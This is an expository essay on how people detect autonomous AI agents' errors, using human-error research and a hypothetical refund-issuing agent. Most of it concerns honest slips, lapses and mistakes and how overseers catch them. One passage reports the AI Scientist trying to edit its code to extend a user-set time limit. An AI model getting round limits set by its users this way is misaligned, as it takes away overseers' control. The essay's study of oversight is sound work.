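# How people detect errors made by autonomous AI agents

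## What counts as an agent's error, and what counts as detecting it?

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal through several steps, using tools and acting without a person approving each step. People use agents to write and repair software, analyse data, browse websites and book travel. Agents make errors, some trivial and some serious, and the overseer is the person responsible for noticing and correcting them. The overseer may be a programmer who has just given the agent a task or a manager who has never watched it work.

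Researchers studied how people notice errors long before AI agents existed. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005), a review, recounts that they first studied the causes and prevention of human error, then turned to how people notice and repair errors after accepting that people will always make some. Most of that work concerns people who catch their own errors, whether from the action itself, from its result, because something blocks them or because a colleague speaks up. Its vocabulary can be adapted to overseeing agents, but its findings do not automatically apply, because an overseer did not perform the action and often knows only the goal and the result.

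### What an agent does, and when a person can look

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as a program that plans and acts on its own to accomplish a user's goals, using tools and interacting with its environment. This excludes programs that only complete code as a developer types. The tools are ordinary software, such as a database search or a payment service. The agent's model writes a request to a tool, known as a "call", which contains values such as a customer number and an amount. The tool returns a result, which the model uses to choose the next call. This continues until the model ends the run or something stops it.

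In a hypothetical example, an online shop's payment system charged some customers twice for a single order in March, and a manager tells an agent to refund every customer whom the shop billed twice that month. The agent has access to the order records and the payment service. It writes a plan to list the March charges, find the pairs that belong to the same order, refund the second charge in each pair, and report the total. Then it works through the customers one by one.

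The run leaves a trace that an overseer can read. It contains the plan, the calls and their results, the model's stated reasons and, for an agent that operates a screen as a person would, screenshots. Some parts are better evidence than others. The entry for a refund comes from the software that carried out the call, so it is good evidence of what the agent did. The model wrote the accompanying explanation of why the customer qualified, and Dhanorkar and colleagues describe such stated reasoning as unreliable.

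A person can look for errors before, during or after an agent's run. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about what they did at each stage. Before a run, some developers wrote standing instructions or a list of things the agent must never delete. Some drafted the plan with the agent, which the researchers call co-planning and treat as a separate kind of oversight. During a run, a developer could read the log of actions and pause or stop the agent. Afterwards, developers reviewed what the agent had produced by reading the changes or running tests. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers. The three-stage sequence also comes partly from the interviewers, who asked about before, during and after. They call it an organising device, and it works well enough as one. The manager in the refund example could read the plan before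 the agent issues any refunds, watch the refunds go out, or compare the finished list with the order records the next morning.

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, has a measure called the time horizon that gives some idea of how much an agent can do between two checks by a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in working time for a human expert, that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success against the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model that METR added to its results in August 2025, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May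 2026 METR warned that its tasks did not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that model capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

A 50% time horizon of 16 hours refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours, or two working days, not to how long the agent runs. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent four times as fast would finish a 16-hour task in four hours, so a manager who starts it in the evening and checks it at breakfast will have seen none of the work. A model with this horizon is about as likely to fail at a 16-hour task as to complete it.

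For a job like the refunds, the time horizon is in one respect the wrong measure, because it reflects the length of each task rather than the number of tasks. METR counts a thousand unrelated one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Each refund takes only minutes, so an agent with a far shorter horizon could still issue hundreds before anyone checked, and a single wrong rule would affect all of them.

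### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Blavier and colleagues start from two definitions of error in the older literature: failure to attain a goal, and deviation from a norm by someone who intended to meet it and was able to. The second is stricter, and its condition about ability is useful for agents too. An agent that issues no refunds because the payment service is offline has not made an error, but it makes one if it then reports the refunds as paid. The norm here is the task as the person who set it meant it. Under this definition, an error can occur without anyone being at fault, and a vague instruction can lead to one just as a faulty model can.

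Blavier and colleagues sort errors using a scheme from the psychologist James Reason, which follows an action from planning, through holding the plan in memory, to execution. They illustrate it with making coffee. In a mistake, the person carries out the plan as intended, but the plan is wrong, as when somebody boils the water before pouring it into the coffee machine because they misunderstand how coffee machines work. In a lapse, the person fails to recall the intention in time, or at all, as when somebody forgets the coffee altogether. In a slip, the plan is right but the action departs from it, as when somebody absent-mindedly pours in milk instead of water.

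All three can happen in the refund run.

- **Slip.** The plan is correct and the records show that one customer is owed $40. In the call to the payment service the amount is $400. The refunds before and after it are right.
- **Lapse.** For the first few hundred records the agent keeps to charges from March. Late in a long run the condition "March only" drops out, and refunds start going to customers with duplicate charges from April.
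- **Mistake.** The plan treats any customer with two charges in March as "billed twice", which takes in people who simply bought two items. The agent then follows this plan faithfully, with the right month and the right amounts, and gives away the price of the second item each time.

For human errors, the scheme depends on intention, and an action counts as a slip because the person meant to do something else. An overseer can apply the scheme to agents without deciding whether they have such intentions, by comparing the task, the stated plan and the executed step, all of which can in principle be read. In a slip, the plan fits the task but a single step departs from the plan. In a lapse, a step also departs from the plan, but it does so by omitting a condition that earlier steps respected, and later steps usually omit it too. In a mistake, the step follows the plan, but the plan does not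 fit the task.

Dhanorkar and colleagues list common reasons that developers report for agents' failures. These include misread requests, errors in dealing with external tools and loss of context, which correspond roughly to mistakes, slips and lapses. One interviewee described an agent that settled an important technical question in one part of a project and hours later, as though it had forgotten, settled it differently in another. This counts as a lapse whether or not the agent literally forgot, because the definition requires only what the developer could see, which is that later steps ignored a decision that earlier steps had followed.

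Errors are harder to classify when an agent rewrites its plan as it goes, as some do. If the new version leaves out "March only", the later refunds still match the current plan. The error then looks like a mistake when judged against the new plan, but like a lapse when judged against the old one. It seems better to call it a lapse, since the agent dropped a condition it had originally included, but an overseer can only tell this if somebody kept the first plan. If an agent states no plan, an overseer can see that a step does not fit the task but has little basis for saying which kind of error produced it.

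The result alone rarely shows what caused an error. Blavier and colleagues use the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's terms, in which the visible form of an error is its phenotype and the cause is its genotype. One phenotype can have several genotypes. An agent told to refund March customers might refund an April customer because it entered the wrong date in one tool call, lost the condition halfway through the task, or made a plan that never mentioned March, and the customer's bank statement would look the same in each case.

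The kind of error also determines when it can be detected. The misreading of "billed twice" is already in the plan, so a manager who reads the plan could catch it before the first refund goes out. The $400 refund and the lost month can't be found there because they haven't happened yet. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report mainly about automated monitoring, similarly recommends layers of checks before an action, during execution and across steps, because no single control catches every failure. The lapse shows why checks across steps are needed. An April refund with the correct amount and a real duplicate charge looks fine by itself, and the error is visible only when the refund is compared with the task or with earlier refunds.

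### Detecting, identifying and recovering

Blavier and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Dieter Zapf and Reason, define detection as realising that an error has occurred, whether or not one knows what it is or how it happened. Identification means knowing which error it is. Recovery means undoing the consequences or, where that is impossible, containing them. Blavier and colleagues credit Abigail Sellen and Donald Norman with separating the three, and note that a person can manage one without the next.

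Suppose the manager expected to pay out about $4,000 and the agent reports a total of $9,000. The manager now knows that something is wrong, which is enough to count as detection, but not which error occurred. One large slip could produce that total, and so could a month of April refunds or a few dozen customers who bought two items. To identify the error, the manager has to check the trace or the order records. The distinction matters because each kind of error needs a different repair. After a slip, somebody has to correct one payment. After a lapse, they have to find where the agent dropped the condition and check everything that follows. After a mistake, every refund in the run is suspect, even if some are correct.

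Recovery can fail even when the first two succeed. Partnership on AI lists financial transactions, deleting data and sending messages among the irreversible actions agents take. The shop can contain the error by writing to customers to ask for the money back, and some will return it. If the error had been detected an hour earlier, while the payments were still in a queue, the manager could have cancelled them.

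### Hits, misses and false alarms

A judgement about whether something is wrong can turn out in four ways. Their usual names come from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed for problems such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen. A hit is reporting an error when there is one, and a miss is passing work that contains an error. A false alarm is reporting an error when there is none. Passing sound work is called a correct rejection in the technical literature, because the reviewer rejects the idea that something is wrong, but "correct approval" is easier to follow here.

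In a hypothetical batch of 100 refunds awaiting approval, 5 are wrong and 95 are sound. Four reviewers each check the whole batch. A reviewer's hit rate is the share of the 5 wrong refunds they reject, and their false-alarm rate is the share of the 95 sound refunds they reject.

| Reviewer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 5 | 0 | 95 | 100% | 100% |
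| Approves everything | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Rejects 20 at random (on average) | 1 | 4 | 19 | 20% | 20% |
| Compares each refund with the order | 4 | 1 | 4 | 80% | 4% |

The first reviewer has the most hits of the four, but would have rejected the whole batch even if all 100 refunds had been sound, so the rejection carries no information about any of them. The chance that a given refund is wrong is 5% both before and after the rejection. When the last reviewer rejects a refund, that chance rises to 50%, because 4 of the 8 rejected refunds are wrong. Detection in this sense requires a reviewer to reject wrong work more often than sound work, and the first three reviewers reject both at the same rate.

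Rejecting every payment stops the five bad ones, but it also leaves 95 customers without money the shop owes them, and the manager learns nothing about the agent.

The share of correct verdicts is also a poor guide, because when errors are rare, a reviewer who never looks can score as well as a careful one. The reviewer who approves everything judges 95 of the 100 refunds correctly. The reviewer who checks each order also gets 95 right, with 4 hits and 91 correct approvals. This is a reason to look for both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate in any study of oversight.

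These rates are hard to measure outside a study. Someone normally checks a rejected refund again and learns whether the rejection was a hit or a false alarm. But a miss looks the same as a correct approval, because in both cases the refund goes out and nobody questions it. To count misses, someone has to know from another source which refunds were wrong, either because a researcher planted the errors or because a customer, an auditor or an accountant found them later.

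## How do people detect their own errors?

Psychologists have mostly studied this by watching people work or by asking them to write down what went wrong. According to Blavier and colleagues, the first experiments devoted solely to error detection were in Allwood and Montgomery's *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (1982). Ten people thought aloud while they solved two statistics problems. They made 56 errors and detected 25 of them, and they eliminated nine more when the experimenters told them to check the step they had just finished. They most often caught an error because a calculation produced an extreme value.

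Blavier and colleagues list four kinds of episode from this work. Suppose somebody is calculating the average height of a class of ten-year-olds. In affirmative evaluation, they compare the answer with what they already know, for instance that it should be near 140 centimetres. In a standard check, they recheck the sums whatever the answer looks like, without suspecting anything in particular. In a direct error hypothesis, they see an answer of 14 metres and immediately suppose they misplaced a decimal point. In error suspicion, they find an answer of 163 centimetres odd for children of that age but cannot say what went wrong.

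*Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) describes a 1984 study in which Allwood used the same method with 16 people. They detected 69% of their errors, including 87% of execution errors, such as a wrong addition, and 52% of errors in the choice of solution method. These two types correspond roughly to slips and mistakes. Direct hypotheses accounted for most of the difference, leading people to 64% of the execution errors but only 23% of the method errors. Suspicion led them to about a quarter of each type, and standard checks led them to 2% of the execution errors and 5% of the method errors. The figures for standard checks may be low because people made few of them, but Alexander does not report how many they made.

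Abigail Sellen later objected that Allwood's categories describe the episodes in which people tend to find errors, but not how they find them. Her objection has some merit, because Alexander treats a direct hypothesis as noticing something about the action, whereas Blavier and colleagues describe it as a reaction to a strange result.

### What people compare when they notice an error

*Detection of Everyday Errors* (Sellen, 1994) draws on a diary study that collected nearly 600 slips and mistakes. Alexander, citing Sellen's 1990 account, reports that 75 people wrote down all the errors they made during the day and how they had detected them. Sellen then sorted the entries by what information had alerted the person and what the person had compared it with.

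In action-based detection, the person notices the error from the action itself, by sight, sound or the feel of the movement. Sometimes the action departs from its plan, as when a typist hits the wrong key, which they can know without looking at the screen. In other cases the movements go smoothly but belong to a different intention, as when somebody who wants coffee makes tea. Because they are making the tea correctly, they will notice the error only when their attention returns to what they originally wanted. A bystander usually cannot detect this kind of error, because they see only a person making tea. To detect either form, the person needs some feedback from the action and must still be able to recall the plan or intention.

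Outcome-based detection starts from a result, usually one that differs from what the person expected. Sellen gives four conditions for it. The person must have an expectation, the effect must be perceptible, the person must be watching for it, and they must connect it with what they did. Suppose a baker sets the oven to 120 degrees instead of 220. They can find the error if they know how a loaf should look after half an hour, the oven has a glass door, they look through it, and they connect the loaf's appearance with the temperature they set. If they notice that the loaf looks wrong but blame the flour, they haven't detected the error.

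Professionals can fail on the last condition too. In a hospital study that Barker published in 1962 and Alexander summarises, staff attributed the complications of wrong medication to the patient's illness or to a reaction to the drug. An expectation can also be too loose to reveal an error. Van Eekhout and Rouse studied 36 marine engineers dealing with faults in a simulated supertanker control room. The engineers sometimes missed an error because what they saw partly matched what they expected. Once they had some confirming evidence, they tended to carry on without looking for contradicting evidence.

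A person can also detect an error from its result by recognising a kind of error they have made before. In January, many people recheck the dates they have written because they know they tend to put the old year. They need some experience of their own errors and a reason to look in the right place, but they don't need to predict the result.

A limiting function is a constraint in the environment that stops the person from continuing. For example, someone who takes the wrong key finds that the door won't open. This mode requires less of the person than any other, since they don't need to be paying attention beforehand, but it works only if the wrong action meets an obstacle. Someone who goes to a neighbour's door by mistake will walk straight in if it has the same lock.

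In the abstract of the 1994 paper, Sellen names three categories of error detection: action, outcome and limiting functions. Blavier and colleagues add a fourth, detection by another person. People depend on this when they watched the wrong aspect of an action and then could not see its effects, or when they did not know the field well enough to have a clear goal. It also requires someone else to be in a position to notice. Woods found that operators easily detect their own slips but need an outsider to catch errors of diagnosis, and Doireau and others found that outside observers detect mistakes more easily than slips. James Reason, whose book *Human Error* (1990) has a chapter on error detection, uses a coarser division: a person monitors their own action, something in the environment reveals the error, or somebody else points it out.

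Alexander also reports that people detected 39.5% of diary errors from the outcome, 15.6% through another person, 11.2% from the action and 7.6% through a limiting function. The remaining 26.2% were lapses, which Sellen set aside because people detect them by a different process. These shares are not detection rates, because a diary contains only the errors that its keeper noticed. They probably also understate action-based detection, since few people would bother to write down a mistyped letter that they corrected within a second.

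### Slips, mistakes and forgotten steps

A slip conflicts with what the person meant to do, so they can notice it by attending to the action or, if they miss it then, by seeing the result. In a mistake, the action matches the intention. Somebody who misreads a timetable and walks to the station for a train that does not run on Sundays is doing what they intended, so nothing about the walk will seem wrong. They find out from the empty platform or from somebody who knows the timetable. They might also catch the error before setting out by thinking about the plan again. Blavier and colleagues point out that people who hold an intention for a while sometimes realise that it clashes with something else they had arranged.

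Even the empty platform is a convenient example, because the traveller definitely expected a train. Rizzo, Parlangeli and colleagues (1996), in *HCI in Italy*, argue that comparison with a prior expectation explains quite well how people detect slips, but not how they detect mistakes. What people know and have in mind changes as they work, and seeing a result can bring to mind the knowledge they use to judge it. The extreme values in Allwood and Montgomery's experiment fit this account, since people can see that an average height of 14 metres for a class is absurd without first predicting the average.

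Rizzo and colleagues add a phase before detection, identification and recovery, in which a mismatch emerges. To detect the error, the person then has to attribute the unwanted result to their own activity. A baker who blames the flour for a bad result has not done this. People often skip phases. For example, someone who sees a garbled word may delete and retype it without identifying which key they got wrong.

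Alexander describes a 1987 experiment by Rizzo and others on how people detect different kinds of error. Sixteen people thought aloud while they searched for items in a database and combined them. They made 1,277 errors and detected 1,097, or 86%. The researchers distinguished two kinds of mistake, following Jens Rasmussen's work on how much conscious effort a task takes. In a rule-based mistake, a person applies a familiar rule where it does not fit, or applies a bad rule. In a knowledge-based mistake, they have no rule to apply and reason their way to a wrong answer. The figures below come from the first of two conditions, in which task difficulty varied over four sessions.

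| How people detected the error | Slips and lapses | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct error hypothesis | 72% | 42% | 15% |
| Error suspicion | 4% | 35% | 57% |
| Standard check | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Undetected | 16% | 14% | 18% |

In the first condition, people missed the three types of error about equally often. They usually knew straight away what had happened when they noticed a slip, but with a knowledge-based mistake they were more often bothered by the result without knowing why. In the second condition, where the item changed between sessions but the record containing it stayed the same, they missed 5% of slips and lapses, 6% of rule-based mistakes and 32% of knowledge-based mistakes. People were clearly worse only at detecting errors in reasoning about something new, and only in the second condition, so these data don't support the general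 claim that people catch slips and miss mistakes.

Omissions are a separate difficulty, which that table hides by grouping slips with lapses. When people forget a step, they have no action to monitor and often no visible effect to notice. Allwood's figures give a rough idea of how often omissions go undetected. People caught 87% of execution errors and 52% of method errors but 69% of errors overall, which implies that they caught only about a quarter of the other errors, more than half of which were skipped steps.

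Experienced people can fail to notice that they have forgotten to do something. *A human error*, a study of errors in air traffic control, includes an interview with a controller who was alone at night, guiding a single light aircraft, and had promised to tell the pilot when to turn for the final approach. Two telephone calls came in, one from the controller's wife, whose car had broken down, and one about an emergency flight. The aircraft flew past the turning point. Nothing alerted the controller until the pilot called to ask whether it was time to turn. The controller has since asked pilots to report in at set distances, so that their calls serve as reminders.

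People who notice their own lapses mostly do so because something reminds them. The reminder may be an object, as when the sight of a bank recalls a payment they meant to make, a nagging sense that a job is unfinished, or a deliberate review of the day's tasks. Blavier and colleagues, citing work by Koriat and others, note that people may wrongly believe they have already carried out an intention and so leave it undone. When asked whether they have done something, people tend to check the result, such as whether there is sugar in the coffee, instead of searching their memory of doing it.

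Alexander's own study suggests that routine inspection is better at detecting lapses than the laboratory figures on standard checks imply. Alexander analysed incident reports that people in aviation had filed with a US safety database. Most of the reported errors were lapses or mistakes, and air traffic control caught most of them. People usually detected a lapse through a routine check of the aircraft's settings or performance, without suspecting that a step had been missed. The reports contained few slips, which Alexander explains by saying that pilots correct most slips before anything worth reporting happens. Like the diaries, the database can't show how many errors nobody noticed.

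### How many errors people catch

*Error-Detection, Task Characteristics, and Some Consequences for Software-Design* (Zapf and colleagues, 1994) reports the highest rate. In its field study, computer users detected 96.5% of their errors. The rate was lower in its two word-processing experiments. Part of this gap may come from how errors were counted. An experimenter who has set the task knows the right answer and can count errors that the participant never noticed. In the field, an error that neither the user nor the researcher notices is left out of the total, which raises the measured detection rate.

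In Barker's hospital study, by contrast, nine nurses noticed none of the 93 medication errors that an observer recorded them making. More than a third of these errors were omitted doses. The study is too small and too old to be a good guide to hospitals today. But it does show that people may notice few of their own errors when an omitted dose has no immediate effect and, as in this hospital, there is no procedure for checking their work against the doctor's orders.

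Zapf and colleagues also found that the computer helped with at most 22% of the errors, and that half were errors that only the users could have detected. Errors in complex planning were the hardest for the computer to help with, as one would expect, since the software has no access to the user's goals. For example, a word processor can flag a misspelt name in a letter, but it can't detect that a correctly spelled name belongs to the wrong client.

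SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024), an article on an aviation safety website, gives average detection rates of 86% for slips and lapses (range 75 to 95%), 73% for rule-based mistakes (50 to 90%) and 70% for knowledge-based mistakes (50 to 80%). The ranges overlap a great deal. The article lists Reason's *Human Error* as further reading but does not identify the studies behind the averages. The averages are best read as a rough ordering, especially as detection in Rizzo's experiment varied so much between two versions of the same task.

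The gap between types of error is wider when correction is counted as well as detection. According to SKYbrary, people detect and correct about 70% of slips and lapses, 50% of rule-based mistakes and 25% of knowledge-based mistakes. If these averages are comparable with those for detection alone, people fail to correct well over half of the knowledge-based mistakes they notice. Sometimes a person knows what is wrong but can do nothing about it. In August 1985, a traffic controller at Assier, in France, sent a train onto a single-track line while a late train was still coming the other way. The controller realised the error almost immediately but had no way to contact the driver. The trains collided head on, killing 35 people.

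Researchers disagree about how task complexity affects these rates. Zapf and colleagues found that people had more trouble detecting errors in complex tasks. Blavier and colleagues conclude from other studies that people make more slips, and detect more of them, as a task becomes more complex, but that complexity doesn't affect the number of mistakes or their detection. They may not mean the same thing by complexity. A task can be complex because it has many steps or because nobody has a clear idea of the right answer, and people lack a standard for judging the result only in the second case.

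### Brain signals that follow an error

Some errors pass too quickly for people to describe them in a diary or aloud. *Errors and Action Monitoring* (Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq, 2020) reviews experiments on such errors. In a typical one, a person presses a button as fast as they can, with the right thumb when a light is blue and with the left when it is yellow. In one experiment, people who pressed the wrong button corrected themselves 179 milliseconds later on average, while an ordinary correct response took 382 milliseconds from when the light appeared. They can't have started again from the light, so they must have relied on some internal signal that the response was wrong.

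One candidate for that signal is a negative wave that electrodes on the scalp pick up when a person mistakenly presses a button with a thumb. The wave, called the error negativity or error-related negativity, begins about 35 milliseconds after the thumb muscle becomes active and before the button registers the press. Researchers found the same wave in a patient who had lost the nerve fibres needed to feel the movement. The brain can apparently compare the command it has sent with a prediction of the result, without waiting for sensations from the hand.

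This wave seems to reflect continuous monitoring that reacts more strongly when something is going wrong, since a smaller version of it appears after correct responses. It also appears when people are unaware of having made an error, so it probably doesn't mark the moment of detection. Blavier and colleagues think a later wave, the error positivity, is a better match for that moment. It follows errors that people have committed, but not correct responses or errors that they stopped in time.

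Those stopped errors are common. Electrodes on the hand sometimes record a burst of activity in the wrong thumb, too weak to press the button, just before the person presses correctly with the other one. People consciously notice only about a third of these partial errors. Vidal and colleagues describe a way to measure how well the monitoring works: the number of errors stopped in time, divided by the number of times the wrong muscle became active. In one study, people stopped 93% when they aimed for accuracy and 71% when they aimed for speed. People in a hurry therefore make more errors partly because they stop fewer of the ones they begin.

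These experiments all study slips, in which participants know which thumb goes with which colour but, under time pressure, make a movement they did not intend. A participant who had misunderstood the instructions and reversed the colours would press the wrong button exactly as planned, and these experiments give no reason to expect the early wave to signal an error. The participant would find out when the experimenter told them. That feedback does produce an error signal in the brain, but only after someone else has detected the mistake.

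## Which ways of detecting errors still work when someone else acted?

A person who presses the wrong button knows which one they meant to press, what they told their thumb to do and what happened, so they can make any comparison that could reveal the error. Someone overseeing an AI agent knows the task they set and usually the result, but they can learn what happened in between only by reading the agent's trace.

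In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does. They studied this gap in a computational biology laboratory whose researchers test coding agents on ordinary lab tasks. An agent can make mistakes both in turning the goal into a plan and in carrying out the plan. Passi and Singh attribute the difficulty to users delegating discretion, meaning judgement about how to do the job, as well as the action they would delegate to most tools. For example, a manager who tells an agent to refund everyone billed twice also leaves it to decide who counts as billed twice, whereas a payment program given a list of names and amounts only makes the payments.

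The manager knows the goal, but knows how the agent interpreted it only if the agent states a plan and the manager reads it. Even then, the manager doesn't know whether the agent is following it. Agents also revise their plans as they encounter errors and new information, so a plan the manager approved may no longer apply. People checking their own work may have planned badly or forgotten their plan, but they seldom have to find out what they were trying to do.

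The table lists the ways people detect their own errors, plus the standard check, and shows how each changes when an agent did the work.

| Way of detecting an error | What it requires | What an overseer has | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling that an action departs from its plan | The command for the action, and feedback from it | Neither | Nobody feels $400 go in instead of $40 |
| Comparing an action with the intention | The intention, and sight of the action | The goal, plus the plan and actions if they read the trace | The manager can compare the call with the order |
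| Comparing a result with an expectation | An expectation, a visible effect, attention, and a link to the action | All four, if they formed an expectation | A total of $9,000 surprises a manager who expected $4,000 |
| Recognising a familiar kind of error | Experience of the errors this actor makes | Some, until the model changes | The manager looks at the last refunds because this agent tends to drop conditions late |
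| Limiting function | An obstacle that stops the wrong action | Only what the agent or other software passes on | The payment service rejects the $400 refund, and only the agent receives the message |
| Another person | Someone in a position to notice | The overseer is now that person | The manager, or a customer, notices the $400 |
| Standard check | A routine, and something to check against | Both, if someone sets them up | The manager compares ten refunds with the orders |

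### What an overseer loses and keeps

People can often feel that they have hit the wrong key, but an overseer can't feel an agent's slip, having neither sent the command nor made the movement. The agent may have a similar check of its own. It might write $400, compare that with the order and change it to $40 before making the call, which leaves the overseer nothing to detect. If the agent misses the slip, the overseer has to detect it some other way. Losing this sense matters most for slips because people catch so many of their own with it.

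An overseer can still compare an action with the intention behind it, but has to do so by reading the trace. Unlike a bystander watching somebody make tea, the overseer knows what was ordered. The manager can see the $400 slip if the trace shows the order next to the call and the manager looks at that entry. The manager can see an April refund if the entry gives the date of the charge and the manager still has "March only" in mind. The trace may be long. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east.

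This comparison doesn't reveal the misreading of "billed twice", because every action fits the plan. Blavier and colleagues hold that, for the same reason, people detect their own mistakes only through the outcome. If the agent writes its plan down before the first refund, the manager can compare the plan with what they wanted, an opportunity that people usually lack when they act themselves. Because the manager didn't write the plan and has no particular reason to find it convincing, this is the only comparison that may get easier when someone else acts.

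Outcome-based detection also still works, but it requires an expectation to compare the result with, and people often delegate a task because they don't know the answer. A manager who doesn't know how many customers the shop charged twice won't be surprised by a refund total of $9,000. The expectation also has to be about a feature of the result that the error changes. Suppose the shop owes 100 customers $40 each, and consider what the agent's final report would contain after each kind of error.

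| Run | Total paid | Number of refunds | Largest refund | Latest charge refunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | $4,000 | 100 | $40 | March |
| Slip: one refund of $400 | $4,360 | 100 | $400 | March |
| Lapse: 30 April charges refunded as well | $5,200 | 130 | $40 | April |
| Mistake: 50 customers who bought two items refunded as well | $6,000 | 150 | $40 | March |

A manager who expects to pay about $4,000 will probably question $6,000 and perhaps $5,200, but $4,360 is close enough to seem right. The slip is visible only in the size of the largest refund. A manager who doesn't know how many customers to expect can use only the last two columns, which reveal the slip and the lapse but not the mistake.

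Specialists can sometimes predict the shape of a result without knowing the answer. A researcher whom Passi and Singh call Ryo checks agents' analyses of walking fruit flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if the two lines don't move in opposition, something has gone wrong. Some errors don't show up in the plot. For example, some programming languages number the first item in a list zero and others number it one, and an agent that ignores the difference can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plotted legs still alternate. In another task, an agent used a single fly to represent the whole group and happened to get an average within the permitted range, so no expectation about the number would have exposed the error.

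People recheck the year when they write a date in January because they know they tend to write the old one. An overseer has to learn which errors an agent tends to make, and that knowledge goes out of date when the developer replaces the model. If the old model dropped conditions late in long runs and the new one misreads instructions, a manager who still checks the end of the list may miss the new errors.

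A general warning that an agent makes errors may help people a little, but it is much less useful than knowing which of its outputs are wrong. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified samples with advice from an AI, and the researchers warned some of them about errors. Afterwards, 93% of the people who had been warned said they had detected errors, against 81.6% of the others. These are people's own reports, so they don't show how many errors either group caught. Among those who reported errors, the two groups' average estimates of how often the AI was wrong were 24.4% and 20.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

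A limiting function works differently when an agent acts, because the obstacle stops the agent and not the overseer. The agent's model receives the error message and may try something else, so a person learns of the obstacle only by checking. Passi and Singh describe a case from 2024, when the company Sakana AI tested the AI Scientist, a system for automating research. Users could limit how long an experiment ran. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

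In the refund run, the payment service might reject a $400 refund of a $40 charge. The agent could then correct the amount or pay the other $360 as store credit, and the manager might not hear about either. Nothing would block the April refunds or the two-item refunds, because those customers did pay the money the agent is returning.

When an agent does the work, no person can catch their own mistake, so detection by another person, a minor route in Sellen's diaries, becomes the main one. There may also be fewer people in a position to notice. Alexander describes several layers of defence in aviation: the pilot who erred, the other pilot, the crews of other aircraft and the staff on the ground. An agent may have only one busy manager behind it. The shop's customers are a further layer, but an uneven one, because someone who should have received $40 and didn't will often complain, while someone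 who received $400 by mistake has less reason to.

The standard check works almost as well when someone else acted, because it never depended on having done the work oneself. The manager can pick ten refunds at random and compare each with the order, whether or not anything looks wrong. In the runs in the table above, a sample of ten would include the single slip 10% of the time, at least one April refund more than 93% of the time, and at least one two-item customer more than 98% of the time. The manager still has to notice the error, and an April refund looks correct to anyone who checks only the amount.

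### People who watch other people

Woods found in 1984 that operators need an outsider to catch their errors of diagnosis, which suggests that distance from the work can help. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) explain that people get stuck through fixation, in which they start with an assessment that fits the early evidence and then fail to revise it as the situation changes. Some consider every explanation except the right one. Others repeat the same action or recheck the same reading without result, or explain away the signs that anything is wrong. Citing a 1987 study, Woods and colleagues report that it usually takes someone with a fresh point of view to break the fixation. Once someone points out the right diagnosis, it seems obvious even to the people who missed it.

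An overseer who is new to an agent's work has a fresh point of view, but can lose it. Woods and colleagues attribute fixation to the immediate context steering people towards one interpretation. An overseer who helped draft the plan, or who has just spent an hour reading the agent's reasons for each step, has been steered by much of the same context as the agent.

According to Blavier and colleagues, Doireau and others (1997) found that outsiders detected 30% of errors, which Blavier and colleagues consider low. It isn't clear whether this means 30% of all errors or 30% of those that somebody detected. Outsiders did better if they were experts in the field, if they were present when the error happened, and if the error was a mistake rather than a slip. Those who detected an error were sure of their judgement, especially the experts.

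A manager who knows the shop's refund policy and reads the plan as the agent produces it is in the best position to detect an error by all these measures. The same manager, searching for one wrong amount the next morning, has only their expertise to rely on. A manager who delegated the job because they don't understand the accounts lacks that expertise too.

*Does effective gaze behavior lead to enhanced performance* (Brams, Hooge and colleagues, 2018) also found an advantage for experts. In the study, 24 pilots and 26 non-pilots watched video clips filmed from a pilot's viewpoint and looked for malfunctions on the instrument panel. The pilots found more, although nobody was flying the aircraft, so at least part of a pilot's skill at noticing trouble carries over to watching.

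Alexander's review of aviation reports allows a rough test of whether outsiders are better at detecting mistakes than slips. From 1,091 reports from commercial passenger flights, Alexander kept 245 that described a specific crew error and how someone had detected it. Where the detector was known, air traffic controllers had found 52.7% of the errors, the person who made the error 24%, and the other pilot 18.8%. The breakdown by type of error follows.

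| Who detected the error | Slips | Lapses | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot who made it | 14% | 26% | 19% |
| The other pilot | 26% | 16% | 22% |
| Air traffic control | 60% | 52% | 56% |
| Other ground staff | 0% | 6% | 3% |

The three types did not differ significantly, so these reports don't support Doireau's finding about mistakes. They can't refute it either, because slips that pilots correct at once never reach the database. Pilots also tend to file reports to gain immunity after a controller has seen a violation, which inflates the controllers' share.

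Controllers can detect errors from outside the cockpit because they gave the instruction and can see what the aircraft does. In one report, a captain cleared to descend to 8,000 feet understood the instruction but entered 3,000 in the altitude alert window. A controller can notice the aircraft passing below 8,000 feet without seeing that entry. If a pilot mishears the instruction, the controller has a further advantage over the pilot, whose actions match the instruction they think they heard. The manager in the refund example also knows the original instruction, but "everyone we billed twice" is much less precise than an altitude.

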